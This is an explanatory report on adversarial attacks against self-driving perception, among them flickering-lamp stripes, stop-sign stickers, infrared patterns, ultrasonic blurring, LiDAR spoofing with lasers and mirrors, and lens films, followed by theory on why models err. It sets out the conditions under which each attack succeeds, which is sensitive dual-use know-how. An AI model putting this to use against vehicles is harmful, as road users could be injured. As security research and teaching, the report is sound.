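# Why attacks on driving models can succeed without fooling a human observer: sensor-level and semantic-level vulnerability

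## What does it mean to attack a driving model without fooling a person?

An automated car depends on its sensors and on the software that interprets their data. Engineers train much of that software on examples of roads, signs and pedestrians. "Driving model" is the general name for any trained component that turns new sensor data into objects, lanes, a planned path or control commands. Since about 2017, security researchers have shown that an attacker can make driving models err while a person looking at the same road still reads it correctly. The car may run a stop sign or brake for no reason the person can see.

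Two quite different attacks can make a classifier misread a stop sign. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, lit a stop sign with a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to follow. A driver sees an ordinary sign under a lamp, but the car's camera records coloured stripes across it. When the researchers knew the internals of the sign classifier, which they had trained themselves, it misread the sign in 81.5% of video frames on average. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, had earlier put black and white stickers on a stop sign. They computed the pattern against a classifier and shaped it like graffiti, which they say most people "expect and ignore". In video filmed from a moving car, the classifier gave the sign the wrong label they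 had chosen, such as a speed limit, in 84.8% of frames.

A driver would presumably read "stop" in both cases. The flickering lamp puts stripes in the camera's image that the driver does not see. The stickers are visible to both the driver and the camera, but the model interprets the sign differently from the driver. A camera that exposed the whole image at once would not record the stripes, but it would not prevent the misreading caused by the stickers.

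### From the scene to the steering

*Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a self-driving car gets from sensing the road to controlling its movement, starting with the sensors. Cameras capture colour and texture. LiDAR scans the surroundings with laser light and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and keeps working in rain and snow, and ultrasonic sensors detect objects within a few metres during parking. Carmakers combine these sensors differently. Chi and colleagues say that Tesla's Autopilot relies mainly on cameras and that Waymo's cars add LiDAR.

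Perception models then turn the recordings into a description of the road. For traffic signs, a detector usually draws a box around the sign, and a classifier then identifies the sign from the contents of the box alone. Both stop-sign attacks targeted the classifier. In the flickering-light experiment, the detector still located the sign almost perfectly while the classifier misidentified it.

After perception, a tracker links the detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. A prediction model estimates where the object will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

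An error can stop having an effect at any point along this route. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of 53 papers, point out that a tracker may carry an object through frames in which the detector missed it, and that a miss at long range may not matter for emergency braking. Guo and colleagues designed their attack around this problem. A sign label that changes from frame to frame might trigger a fail-safe, such as an emergency stop or a return to manual driving, so they aimed for the same wrong label over many consecutive frames. An attack's success therefore needs to be measured at two levels. Model-level success is a wrong output from one model, and system-level success is a wrong action by the whole vehicle. The most informative tests of system-level success run in closed loop, meaning that the car's actions change what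 its sensors record next.

The pipeline just described is modular, meaning engineers build and tune each stage separately. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that errors pass down such a chain, and that later stages can amplify a perception error as well as absorb it. End-to-end models replace the chain with one network that maps sensor data directly to a path or to controls. Some still produce object lists along the way. In those that don't, there may be no "stop sign" label for an attacker to falsify or an engineer to inspect, in which case the attack shows up only as a different path or different controls.

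A driving system can use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, in two ways. In what Hu and colleagues classify as single-system designs, the VLM itself produces the driving action, either as words and number tokens or through a small added output network. In dual-system designs, it reasons slowly about the scene and passes guidance to a faster planner, which computes the path and can enforce physical and safety limits. The benchmark *DriveAction* (2025) describes the VLM in these hybrid designs as a separate module that gives "low-frequency driving suggestions". If an attack causes the VLM to give bad suggestions, whether the car follows them depends on the planner.

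Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry-grade systems were mostly modular and that end-to-end designs were used only for demonstrations. The survey by Hu and colleagues shows that research has since moved well past that point, although it covers published models, not vehicles on the road. Most of the older attack results concern a single perception model of the kind used in modular systems, and they do not automatically carry over to a system without that model.

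### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker makes an adversarial example by changing an input *x*, whose correct label is *y*, into *x′*, so that the model's output *f*(*x′*) is no longer *y* but a person shown *x′* would still answer *y*. The change is called the perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "adversarial example" in much this way in its *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy, where people still recognise the altered image as a member of its original class. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whatever a person would make of it. That suits spam and malware, where nobody is looking, but this report needs the narrower definition because it asks why the person and the car disagree.

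Attackers try to cause different kinds of errors. A hiding attack keeps the model from detecting a real object, such as the vehicle ahead, which may lead to a collision. An appearing attack makes the model detect an object that is not there. Shen and colleagues describe this as a way to strand a car in front of a phantom obstacle and block the traffic behind it. The two stop-sign attacks are neither kind, because the model still detects the sign but mislabels it. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the incorrect label in advance, and untargeted if any error will do.

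An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the attacker's aim. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute directly which change to the input will do the most damage, while a black-box attacker doesn't have access to those internals. NIST places a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its trained parameters.

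"Black-box" means different things in different papers, however. Guo and colleagues use it for an attacker who has a running copy of the victim's classifier and can query it at will. In the taxonomy of Shen and colleagues, a black-box attacker has no access to anything inside the vehicle, which makes the attack much harder and puts the attacker closer to the position of a stranger at the roadside.

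An attacker with no access to the target model would have to rely on transfer, which is when an attack designed against one model also works on another. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, attacks it with white-box methods, and hopes that the target makes the same mistake. NIST cites evidence that the boundaries separately trained models learn between classes partly overlap, which would explain why this sometimes works. Chi and colleagues consider transfer the realistic case for commercial cars, whose models are secret. But two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey assumed white-box access, and only 9.3% were black-box.

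### Where the person and the model part

To define the two kinds of vulnerability more exactly, let *s* be the road scene and *s′* the same scene under attack. The person receives *E*(*s*), the scene as captured by the eye, and the model receives *C*(*s*), the scene as captured by the car's sensor.

An attack is sensor-level when *E*(*s′*) looks the same to the person as *E*(*s*) but *C*(*s′*) differs from *C*(*s*), because the sensor records a signal that the person cannot see or resolve. An attack is semantic-level when the person can see the change and the sensor also records it, but the person judges it harmless or irrelevant while the model acts on it.

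Showing the driver the camera's image would distinguish the two attacks. Under the flickering lamp, the driver would see coloured stripes that had not been visible on the road. In the sticker attack, the driver would see nothing in the image that they had not already seen through the windscreen.

A sensor-level attack usually needs a weakness in the model too. When Guo and colleagues projected random stripes instead of ones optimised against the classifier, its error rate stayed close to zero. The way the camera records images hid the attack from people, but the optimised pattern caused the error. The level of an attack therefore indicates where person and model first diverge, and a sensor-level attack may then exploit the same weakness as a sticker.

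The way the attacker delivers the perturbation also doesn't determine its level. Shen and colleagues sort attacks by delivery: changes to the physical world, signals that exploit the properties of a sensor, and break-ins to the car's software. They class a translucent film with coloured spots, stuck on the camera lens, as a sensor attack, though anyone who inspects the lens can see it. The flickering lamp shines on the sign, not the camera, but it is still sensor-level because the eye misses its effect.

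The semantic level covers two human responses. People ignore some patterns, such as graffiti, dirt, shade or printed blotches, because they mean nothing for driving. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker has optimised against a model and placed in the scene, fits this case if people take it for one of these. People understand other content but do not act on it. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians in shirts with road signs printed on them. They describe this as an ordinary nuisance that self-driving cars must handle, not as an attack, but it illustrates the second response. A driver can read the speed limit on the shirt and knows that it applies to nobody. A model that had learned to ignore every meaningless blotch could still obey the speed limit, because it recognises the sign but cannot tell whether the sign applies.

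Some effective sabotage is neither sensor-level nor semantic-level. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker could knock the stop sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works on any model. It may also work on a human driver, at least one who does not know the junction. They use this point to challenge research on subtle perturbations, asking why an attacker would bother with one. They partly answer the question themselves, noting that a less noticeable attack gives the attacker deniability and may last longer before somebody removes it.

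Authors use the word "semantic" for different things. Shen and colleagues use "semantic AI security" as the name of their field, referring to two engineering gaps. The first is between what an attacker can do on the road, such as attaching a sticker, and the pixel changes that reach the model. The second is between a model's error and the vehicle's behaviour. Neither gap involves human judgement, and many of the attacks they survey are sensor-level in the sense used above. Other authors reserve "semantic attack" for changes that leave a scene looking natural, which would exclude a garish printed patch that people merely ignore. "Semantic segmentation", a common term in the driving literature, is the task of assigning every pixel or LiDAR point to a class such as road or pedestrian.

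Much of the theory comes from digital attacks, in which the researcher edits the pixel values of an image file directly. Typically, the researcher searches for the perturbation *δ* that most increases the model's error on *x* + *δ*, where *x* is the original image, while keeping the size of *δ* below a fixed limit. Doing this to a moving car would require access to its image stream, and an intruder with that much access has simpler options. Digital attacks are still useful in the laboratory because the person and the model receive the same file, so any disagreement between them must come from how each interprets the image, not from differences between eye and camera.

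Its results don't apply directly to traffic. Eykholt and colleagues warn that a camera may fail to register very faint perturbations, and that an attacker on the road cannot change the background behind a sign. The size limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which is a large change under the usual measures even though a person hardly notices it.

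### Three claims about the observer

The claim that an attack does not fool a person can mean that the person does not notice it, notices it but is not misled, or does not intervene. Each of these meanings needs its own evidence.

Gilmer and colleagues use the term "indistinguishable perturbation" for a change that a human cannot detect at all. Guo and colleagues claim this only for the flicker of the lamp, since the lamp itself is in plain view. They base the claim on a general limit of human vision, which stops resolving flicker somewhere between 50 and 90 cycles per second. There is no such fixed limit for visible changes. According to Gilmer and colleagues, whether people spot a difference depends on how long they have to look and whether they have any motive to look for one. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) replaces the observer with a formal "distinguisher", a function with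 human-like abilities that returns one of two verdicts on each image. That is convenient for proofs, but a driver glancing at a sign for half a second judges much less consistently.

For stickers, the more natural claim is that a driver notices the marks but still reads "stop". Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of perturbation content-preserving, and they distinguish it from a non-suspicious input, which would look real to a person. The difference matters in practice because a driver might read a defaced sign correctly and still report it to the council. Eykholt and colleagues claim both properties for their stickers, but their percentages measure the classifier's responses, and they support their claims about people by pointing out that graffiti on road signs is common.

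Whether anyone intervenes depends on who is in the car. Under the Society of Automotive Engineers' automation levels, as Shen and colleagues summarise them, a Level 2 driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver's seat, so a passenger in a driverless taxi can notice the stickers and read the sign correctly but have no brake to press. A Level 2 driver may never suspect the lamp or the stickers, but can still prevent the accident by seeing a stop sign and realising in time that the car is not slowing down.

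## How can a signal reach a car's sensor but not the human eye?

Cameras respond to light at a different speed and over a different range of wavelengths than human eyes do. Cars also rely on signals that people do not see, such as the laser echoes a LiDAR measures and the motion readings used to stabilize a camera's image. A sensor-level attacker can exploit any of these differences, but only against certain sensors, in certain light and from certain positions.

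### Flicker too fast for the eye

The flickering lamp in the stop-sign attack works because of how most car cameras record a frame. Guo and colleagues note that Tesla and Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo driving platform, both use CMOS image sensors, which cost less than CCD sensors. Instead of exposing the whole frame at once, as a CCD sensor does, a CMOS sensor usually has a rolling shutter that exposes the image row by row from top to bottom, so each row captures the scene slightly later than the one above.

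Capturing one frame takes

capture time = number of rows × readout time per row + exposure time,

where the readout time is the delay between one row and the next, and the exposure time is how long each row collects light. Suppose a camera has 1,000 rows and a readout time of 20 microseconds. It needs 20 milliseconds to work down the rows, plus one exposure. A lamp flickering at 500 Hz completes a cycle every 2 milliseconds, so it goes through ten cycles in that time. Rows that collect light while the lamp is bright come out bright, and rows that collect it while the lamp is dim come out dim. The image shows about ten bands, spaced 100 rows apart. If the lamp's red, green and blue light vary separately, the bands are coloured. A person sees only steady light, because 500 Hz is far above the eye's limit of 50 to 90 Hz.

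So far the example assumes a very short exposure. In reality each row records the average of the light that arrives during its exposure. If that lasts 0.2 milliseconds, a tenth of a flicker cycle, the average barely differs from the lamp's brightness at that moment and the bands stay sharp. If it lasts 2 milliseconds, every row collects exactly one full cycle, whatever point in the cycle it starts from. All rows then receive the same amount of light and the bands vanish. For a lamp whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave with frequency *f*, an exposure of length *t* reduces the contrast of the bands to

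|sin(π*ft*)| / (π*ft*)

of its full value. At 500 Hz that gives 64% for a 1-millisecond exposure, zero for 2 milliseconds and 21% for 3 milliseconds. Faint bands can reappear after the first zero, but the overall trend is downwards.

Distance also weakens the pattern. In the same camera, a sign that fills 100 rows shows one full cycle of the flicker, while at twice the distance it fills 50 rows and shows half a cycle. The attacker could fit more stripes onto the distant sign by making the lamp flicker faster, but then each exposure would average over more of the cycle.

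Guo and colleagues tested their system, GhostStripe, on a real road. They mounted the default main camera from Apollo's reference hardware behind a car's windscreen and drove towards full-size signs at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days. With a simple repeating flicker, the classifier misread the stop sign in 54.5% of frames. The wrong label varied because the stripes kept moving across the sign, and the most common one appeared in only 22.4% of frames.

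The stripes moved for two reasons. First, they shift from one frame to the next unless the time between frames contains a whole number of flicker cycles. At 30 frames per second, for example, a 500 Hz lamp completes 16⅔ cycles between frames, so each frame starts two thirds of a cycle further on than the last. Second, the sign grows and shifts in the image as the car approaches. GhostStripe therefore synchronized its flicker with the camera's frame rate and used a roadside tracker to measure the car's distance so that the lamp could adjust.

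With those corrections and white-box access, the system reached the 81.5% average error rate given earlier, without anyone touching the car. But the attacker could not choose which wrong label the classifier gave, because controlling where the stripes fall on the sign requires knowing exactly when each frame starts. In the best run, the classifier gave the same wrong label in 94% of frames, but across all runs the most common wrong label accounted for only about half.

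Choosing which label the classifier gives requires access to the car. Guo and colleagues clamped a sensor onto the camera's power wire, where changes in the current revealed when each frame started. They suggest that a colluding garage could do this during maintenance. Knowing the timing, they aimed for "priority road", which conflicts directly with "stop". The classifier gave that label in 83.2% of frames on average and 97% in the best run. The paper's introduction gives the two best-run figures, 94% and 97%, which are well above the averages.

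As expected from the arithmetic, the attack needed a short exposure. On a one-tenth-scale road in the laboratory, the targeted attack failed at every distance when each row collected light for 1/250 of a second, but worked across the range of distances at 1/750 of a second or less. Guo and colleagues argue that this hardly restricts the attacker, because a moving car's camera usually needs exposures below 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. Such short exposures are easier by day, because a camera needs longer to gather enough light at night. But sunlight also adds light to every row, which reduces the lamp's share, and the attack became less effective as the researchers turned up the ambient light. They advise an attacker to consider avoiding signs in direct sun. The attack therefore works best when there is enough light for a short exposure but not so much that daylight overwhelms the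 lamp.

The sign's shape also mattered. In a stationary test, the untargeted attack made the classifier misread a yield sign in 54.8% of frames with white-box access and in none with black-box access, probably because of the sign's distinctive inverted triangle. Speed made no noticeable difference between 10 and 30 km/h.

The attacker must also tailor the attack to a particular car. GhostStripe requires the attacker to have a copy of the car's sign classifier and to know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, which manufacturers often publish. The pattern usually fails against a camera with different specifications, and the system can attack only one approaching car at a time.

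Earlier rolling-shutter attacks were harder to aim. In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Köhler and colleagues shone a laser into the camera lens. According to Guo and colleagues, the resulting stripes made an object detector miss up to 75% of objects. Keeping a beam on the lens of a moving car is difficult, whereas GhostStripe only has to light a stationary sign. Projectors can also exploit the eye's slowness by showing a recognisable image too briefly for people to notice, although that attack works through what the image depicts.

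### Light beyond the visible range

People can't see light with a wavelength above about 760 nanometres. As Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues explain in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), typical CMOS sensors also respond to near-infrared light, from 780 to 1,000 nanometres. Silicon converts this light into electric charge just as it converts visible light, and the filters that separate red, green and blue let some of it through. An ordinary colour camera has no separate channel for infrared, so the extra charge changes the red, green and blue values. Depending on the sensor, an area lit by infrared looks red, purple or magenta in the image, while a person standing next to it sees no change.

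A filter in front of the sensor can block near-infrared light, but many cars lack one. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, attribute this partly to cost and partly to performance, because a filter makes a camera worse in low light and can make lane markings harder to detect. They cite the Tesla Model 3 as a car without one, and say that Mobileye and Mercedes have chosen sensing systems that remain sensitive to near-infrared. The attacks below would have little or no effect on a camera that blocks infrared well.

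At the NDSS security conference in 2024, researchers presented an attack that reflects an infrared laser off part of a traffic sign. Guo and colleagues describe how the reflection appears as a purple or magenta area in the camera's image and causes sign recognition to fail. Because the laser points at the sign, the attacker does not have to track a moving lens. But according to Zimmer and colleagues, the equipment costs thousands of dollars, and large laser spots allow too few patterns for the attacker to control which wrong label the classifier assigns. The attacker could not, for example, reliably make it read a stop sign as a particular speed limit.

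Zimmer and colleagues tried to make targeted infrared attacks possible by lighting the whole sign with infrared except where a pattern of small squares blocked the light. The camera recorded shifted colours everywhere on the sign except in the squares. Each square was several pixels wide because very fine detail would be lost in projection. To find a pattern that would still work as the car moved, the researchers simulated changes in brightness, alignment and viewing angle during the search.

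In physical tests, the researchers reached a maximum success rate of 100%. They tested the attack in various lighting conditions, at different distances and angles, and from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They report success rates up to 20.47% higher than those of earlier methods, including one with white-box access. Before publishing, they informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker Onsemi.

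To search for an attack with this method, an attacker must submit images to the classifier and read the probability it assigns to each label, but does not touch the car or need the classifier's internals. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that a debug interface could provide this access, or that attackers could watch how their own car's dashboard displays an altered sign. However, a dashboard normally shows only the chosen label, which gives much less information than a full set of probabilities.

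Kühr and colleagues produced near-infrared patterns with rotating blades fitted with lights. Shops and trade shows sometimes use visible-light versions, which appear to draw a picture in mid-air because the eye merges the lights' successive positions. The researchers placed their device in front of traffic signs. A person sees no picture, but a camera records one if its exposure lasts for at least one full rotation.

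GhostStripe needs a short exposure because a long one averages its stripes away, but the rotating-blade attack by Kühr and colleagues needs a long exposure to capture its whole pattern. At 1/500 of a second, the blades would have to turn 500 times a second to complete the pattern. Kühr and colleagues therefore limit their attack to dawn and night, when typical cameras expose for longer. Low-power lights are also enough in the dark.

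The researchers tested two kinds of sign, distances of up to 20 metres and 12 machine-learning models, and report high success rates across these conditions. Some of the models were general image classifiers that weren't trained specifically on traffic signs and are unlikely to be used in driving systems. To decide where to place the device, the researchers digitally superimposed the pattern on a photograph of the sign at many positions and counted the errors at each. This required no knowledge of the models' internals, but an attacker does need to know whether the target's camera lacks an infrared filter.

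The attacker has to attach the device to the sign beforehand, but can then leave and switch on the pattern remotely when a particular vehicle approaches. People can't see the infrared light, but they can see the device itself. Kühr and colleagues say that the spinning blades look transparent and hardly cover the sign. A driver passing at speed may well miss them, though someone standing at the junction is more likely to notice the motor.

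### Sound that blurs the image

Sound can disturb a camera through its image stabiliser. Some cameras contain an inertial sensor that measures how the camera shakes. The stabiliser uses the sensor's readings to move the lens or shift the image in the opposite direction. A common type of inertial sensor has a tiny suspended mass that moves when the camera moves. Sound at the right frequency can make this mass vibrate while the camera is still.

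Ji, Cheng and colleagues used this effect in *Poltergeist* (2021). According to Guo and colleagues, the sound interferes with the inertial sensor and triggers unwanted motion compensation. The stabiliser corrects for a movement that never took place, which blurs the picture. An object detector may then miss an object or misidentify it. A person looking at the road sees a sharp scene and, if the sound is ultrasonic, hears nothing.

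This attacker does not need to put anything in the scene, but needs to know which frequency affects the inertial sensor. The sound must also be strong enough when it reaches the car, which is harder to achieve from farther away, and it has no effect on a camera without this kind of stabiliser. Guo and colleagues point out that the Poltergeist work focused on causing detection errors in single frames, not on keeping those errors stable over time. A tracker that carries objects through a few bad frames could therefore compensate for some of the errors.

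### False echoes in a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR emits pulses of light, usually infrared, which people can't see, and measures how long each pulse takes to return. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. An echo from an object 10 metres away arrives after about 67 nanoseconds. If an attacker fires a similar, equally invisible pulse that reaches the sensor at that moment, the LiDAR may record a point at 10 metres where there is only air. Enough false points in a plausible arrangement produce an appearing attack, in which the car detects an object that isn't there. In a hiding attack, the false pulses have to displace or drown out the echoes from a real object.

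The timing has to be precise, because an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres. The attacker must also keep the beam on a small receiver as the car approaches.

Most early work tested a single older LiDAR whose pulses followed a predictable schedule. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine sensors from older and newer generations. Some newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when a false echo should arrive and cannot easily make a phantom car appear at a chosen distance. The researchers found that an attacker can still remove objects without matching the sensor's timing, by sending pulses so often that false echoes replace many of the real ones and scatter the points that would have outlined the object. Random timing therefore protects better against attacks that add objects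 than against attacks that hide them.

An attacker can also redirect the LiDAR's own light. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used flat mirrors to make objects appear where there were none and to hide real ones. A LiDAR calculates positions as though every beam travelled out and back in a straight line. If a beam hits a mirror 12 metres away, continues 8 metres to a parked car and returns along the same path, the LiDAR records a point 20 metres away in the original direction. The parked car appears behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. If the mirror sends the beam towards open space instead, no echo comes back, and a real object covered by the mirror disappears from the scan.

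A later version of the work appears in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle-security conference. Its abstract reports that a mirror of 0.18 square metres, about the size of a small poster, could create false detections with a 74% "Vehicle" classification. The researchers also traced these errors through a full vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and found that the errors could trigger emergency braking.

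Mirrors remove the need to synchronise precisely with the sensor. In the threat model of *MirrorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending against mirror attacks, the attacker needs only access to the roadside. The mirrored board emits nothing and contains no electronics. The attacker can also choose the phantom's shape by parking a vehicle where the mirror will reflect it. Yahia and colleagues modelled how the phantom's position, number of points and probability of appearing depend on distance, angle and mirror area. Because a fixed board cannot adapt to the car's speed or path, a mirror set up for one line of approach may do little to a car that arrives along another.

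This mirror attack does not fit neatly into the sensor level, because a driver can see the mirror and recognise what it reflects. Only the false points in the LiDAR scan are invisible to the driver. The mismatch between what the car detects and what the driver sees still begins in the measurement, because the LiDAR records the reflection as a solid object.

Other reflective surfaces cause different errors. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which highly reflective objects changed the strength of the echoes and the measured distances, causing detectors to miss objects. In Shadow Hack, an attack by Kobayashi and colleagues, shiny sheets on the ground reflected the laser light away. The missing ground echoes resembled the shadow a real object would cast in the scan, and detectors reported an object there. *MirrorDrift* itself uses a moving mirror to attack localisation,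 in which the car works out its position by matching each new scan against earlier ones. False points that move between scans can spoil the match, so the car's estimate of its position drifts from the truth.

Capraru, Lupu and colleagues found no systematic analysis of how rain affects LiDAR spoofing, whether the attacker inserts objects or hides them. Raindrops scatter laser light and weaken echoes, which could interfere with both the attacker's signal and the real ones. Success rates measured in dry conditions may therefore change considerably in rain.

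Carmakers often combine cameras with LiDAR so that one can catch the other's errors. That works best when the two fail independently. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, simulates an attacker using infrared light against the camera while spoofing the LiDAR. The combined attack exposed a weakness in how the system combines the two sensors. The result is a proof of concept, and on a real road the attacker would have to meet the conditions for both attacks at once.

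### Interference with the sensor itself

An attacker with physical access to the car can change how light enters the sensor without altering the road scene. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues did this with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle, in a paper USENIX listed as the best at its 2026 vehicle-security conference. Placed over a camera or LiDAR, the film shifts the whole field of view, so the sensor records a different part of the surroundings from the one the driving software expects.

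The researchers tested the idea in simulation, in the laboratory and on a real autonomous research vehicle. A shift of 20° strongly affected lane detection and LiDAR-based estimates of the vehicle's own movement. At that angle, an object 10 metres straight ahead would appear roughly 3.5 metres to one side, about the width of a traffic lane. The researchers warn that the error could take the vehicle into the opposite lane.

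Object detectors remained almost as confident as before but placed objects in the wrong positions. The film shifts the whole view and leaves each object's appearance largely intact, so a detector can still recognise a car or a pedestrian. A safety check that looks only for a drop in detection confidence would probably miss the attack.

This attacker does not have to optimise a pattern or aim at a moving target, but must attach the film to the sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) points out that both kinds of sensor are accessible from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape. The driver's view through the windscreen stays normal. However, anyone who inspects or cleans the sensor may find the film, and removing it ends the attack.

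*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes damage that is harder to undo. The attacker scratches the front of the camera's optics so that a suitable bright light produces a streak across the image, which distorts the model's estimates of distance. A person looking at the same light sees no streak. The streak forms only when such a light is in view, so the attacker has to wait for one or provide it.

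A scratch or film on a car's sensor travels with the car, so the attacker needs access only once and does not have to know where the car will go. It affects only that car, whereas an altered sign or a roadside mirror can affect many passing cars, but only at one place.

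## Why does a pattern that people ignore change a model's output?

In the flickering-lamp experiment, optimised stripes made the sign classifier misidentify signs, but random stripes hardly affected it. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for that difference.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation based on simple arithmetic. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

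output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

For an image, each input is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most a small amount *e*. The most damaging choice is to add *e* wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every term then pushes the output in the same direction, and the output rises by

*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

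A hypothetical linear model steers a car from a small colour image, about 183 pixels square. The image has roughly 100,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output is a steering angle in degrees. Every weight has a size of 0.01. If an attacker changes each input by 0.01 in the direction that increases the angle, the angle shifts by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10 degrees. Each change is only about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

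Random changes of the same size have far less effect. Each one shifts the angle by 0.0001 degrees to the left or right, and most of these shifts cancel. The typical total is 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.03 degrees, which is about 300 times smaller than the aligned shift. The gap grows with the number of inputs. Unless the weights shrink, ten times as many inputs make the aligned shift ten times larger but the random shift only about three times larger.

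The same sum shows why printed patches tend to be bold. A patch that covers 1% of this image changes only 1,000 inputs. If it changes each by 0.5, half of the full brightness range, the angle shifts by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 degrees. The attacker uses strong contrast to make up for the small area, so must rely on people ignoring a pattern they can plainly see.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tested the argument on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the direction of the weights, the classifier got 99% wrong, although people can still easily read digits altered that much.

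A deep network has no single list of weights from input to output, so the researchers used its gradient instead, which measures how much the model's error would grow with a tiny change in each input. They treated the gradient as the list of weights and moved every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign at that pixel. One deep network misread 89.4% of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Similar networks trained on randomly disturbed digits still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial ones. This follows from the arithmetic, because random changes mostly cancel, so training on them does little to prepare a network for aligned changes.

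The linear explanation is only an approximation for deep networks. Many of them compute functions made of linear pieces, each with its own weights. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests whether an ordinary image and its adversarial version lie within the same piece, as the linear explanation assumes. The path between them crossed many pieces, and the gradient-sign direction tended to cross more than a random direction.

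In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked SimLingo, a driving model that plans a path from camera images. A single gradient step moved the planned path by 2.6 metres on average in daytime scenes. An attack that took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each one moved it by 6.8 metres. If both attacks had the same size limit, this difference suggests that SimLingo is not fully linear, because recalculating the gradient would not strengthen an attack on a linear model.

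The arithmetic explains how faint changes can add up to a large error, but it predicts the size of that error poorly. It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people find meaningless. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, could in principle keep its output constant under small changes to each training image, but ordinary training does not require this.

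### Useful patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that patterns that people ignore carry information. A classifier is trained only to label images correctly, so it will use anything in them that helps, whether or not a person could see it.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. In a task with two classes, the label *y* is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that

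average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* greater than zero.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change *δ* to each image:

average of the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* greater than zero.

Suppose a classifier recognises stop signs using two features. One measures the red octagon and has an average agreement of 0.9 with the label, and the other measures a fine pattern in the pixels and has an average agreement of 0.3. If an attacker can lower either by 0.5, the octagon's agreement falls to 0.4, which still favours the right answer, but the fine pattern's falls to −0.2, which favours the wrong one. Ilyas and his co-authors call the fine pattern a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training doesn't discourage the classifier from using it, because it improves accuracy on images that nobody has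 tampered with.

To find out whether such features exist in real images, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They chose a different class for each photograph and added a faint perturbation that made a standard classifier predict that class. A photograph of a cat, for example, might be classified as a deer. They then changed each label to match the new class, trained a new classifier from scratch on thousands of these image-label pairs, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

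If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about real deer. It did much better than that:

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

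CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. In the last row, every cat in the training set carried the label "deer". A classifier that relied on visible content would therefore have called real cats deer and scored close to zero. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, which it could only do by learning the faint patterns and using them on normal photographs, where they point to the correct class.

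This account also explains why attacks transfer between models. Two models that learn from similar images will probably pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that exploits them in one should work on the other. Ilyas and his co-authors trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original model most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

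On this view, a "non-robust" feature is a real regularity in the photographs, and it is called non-robust only because people would regard the altered image as unchanged.

### Some attacks exploit flaws in a single model

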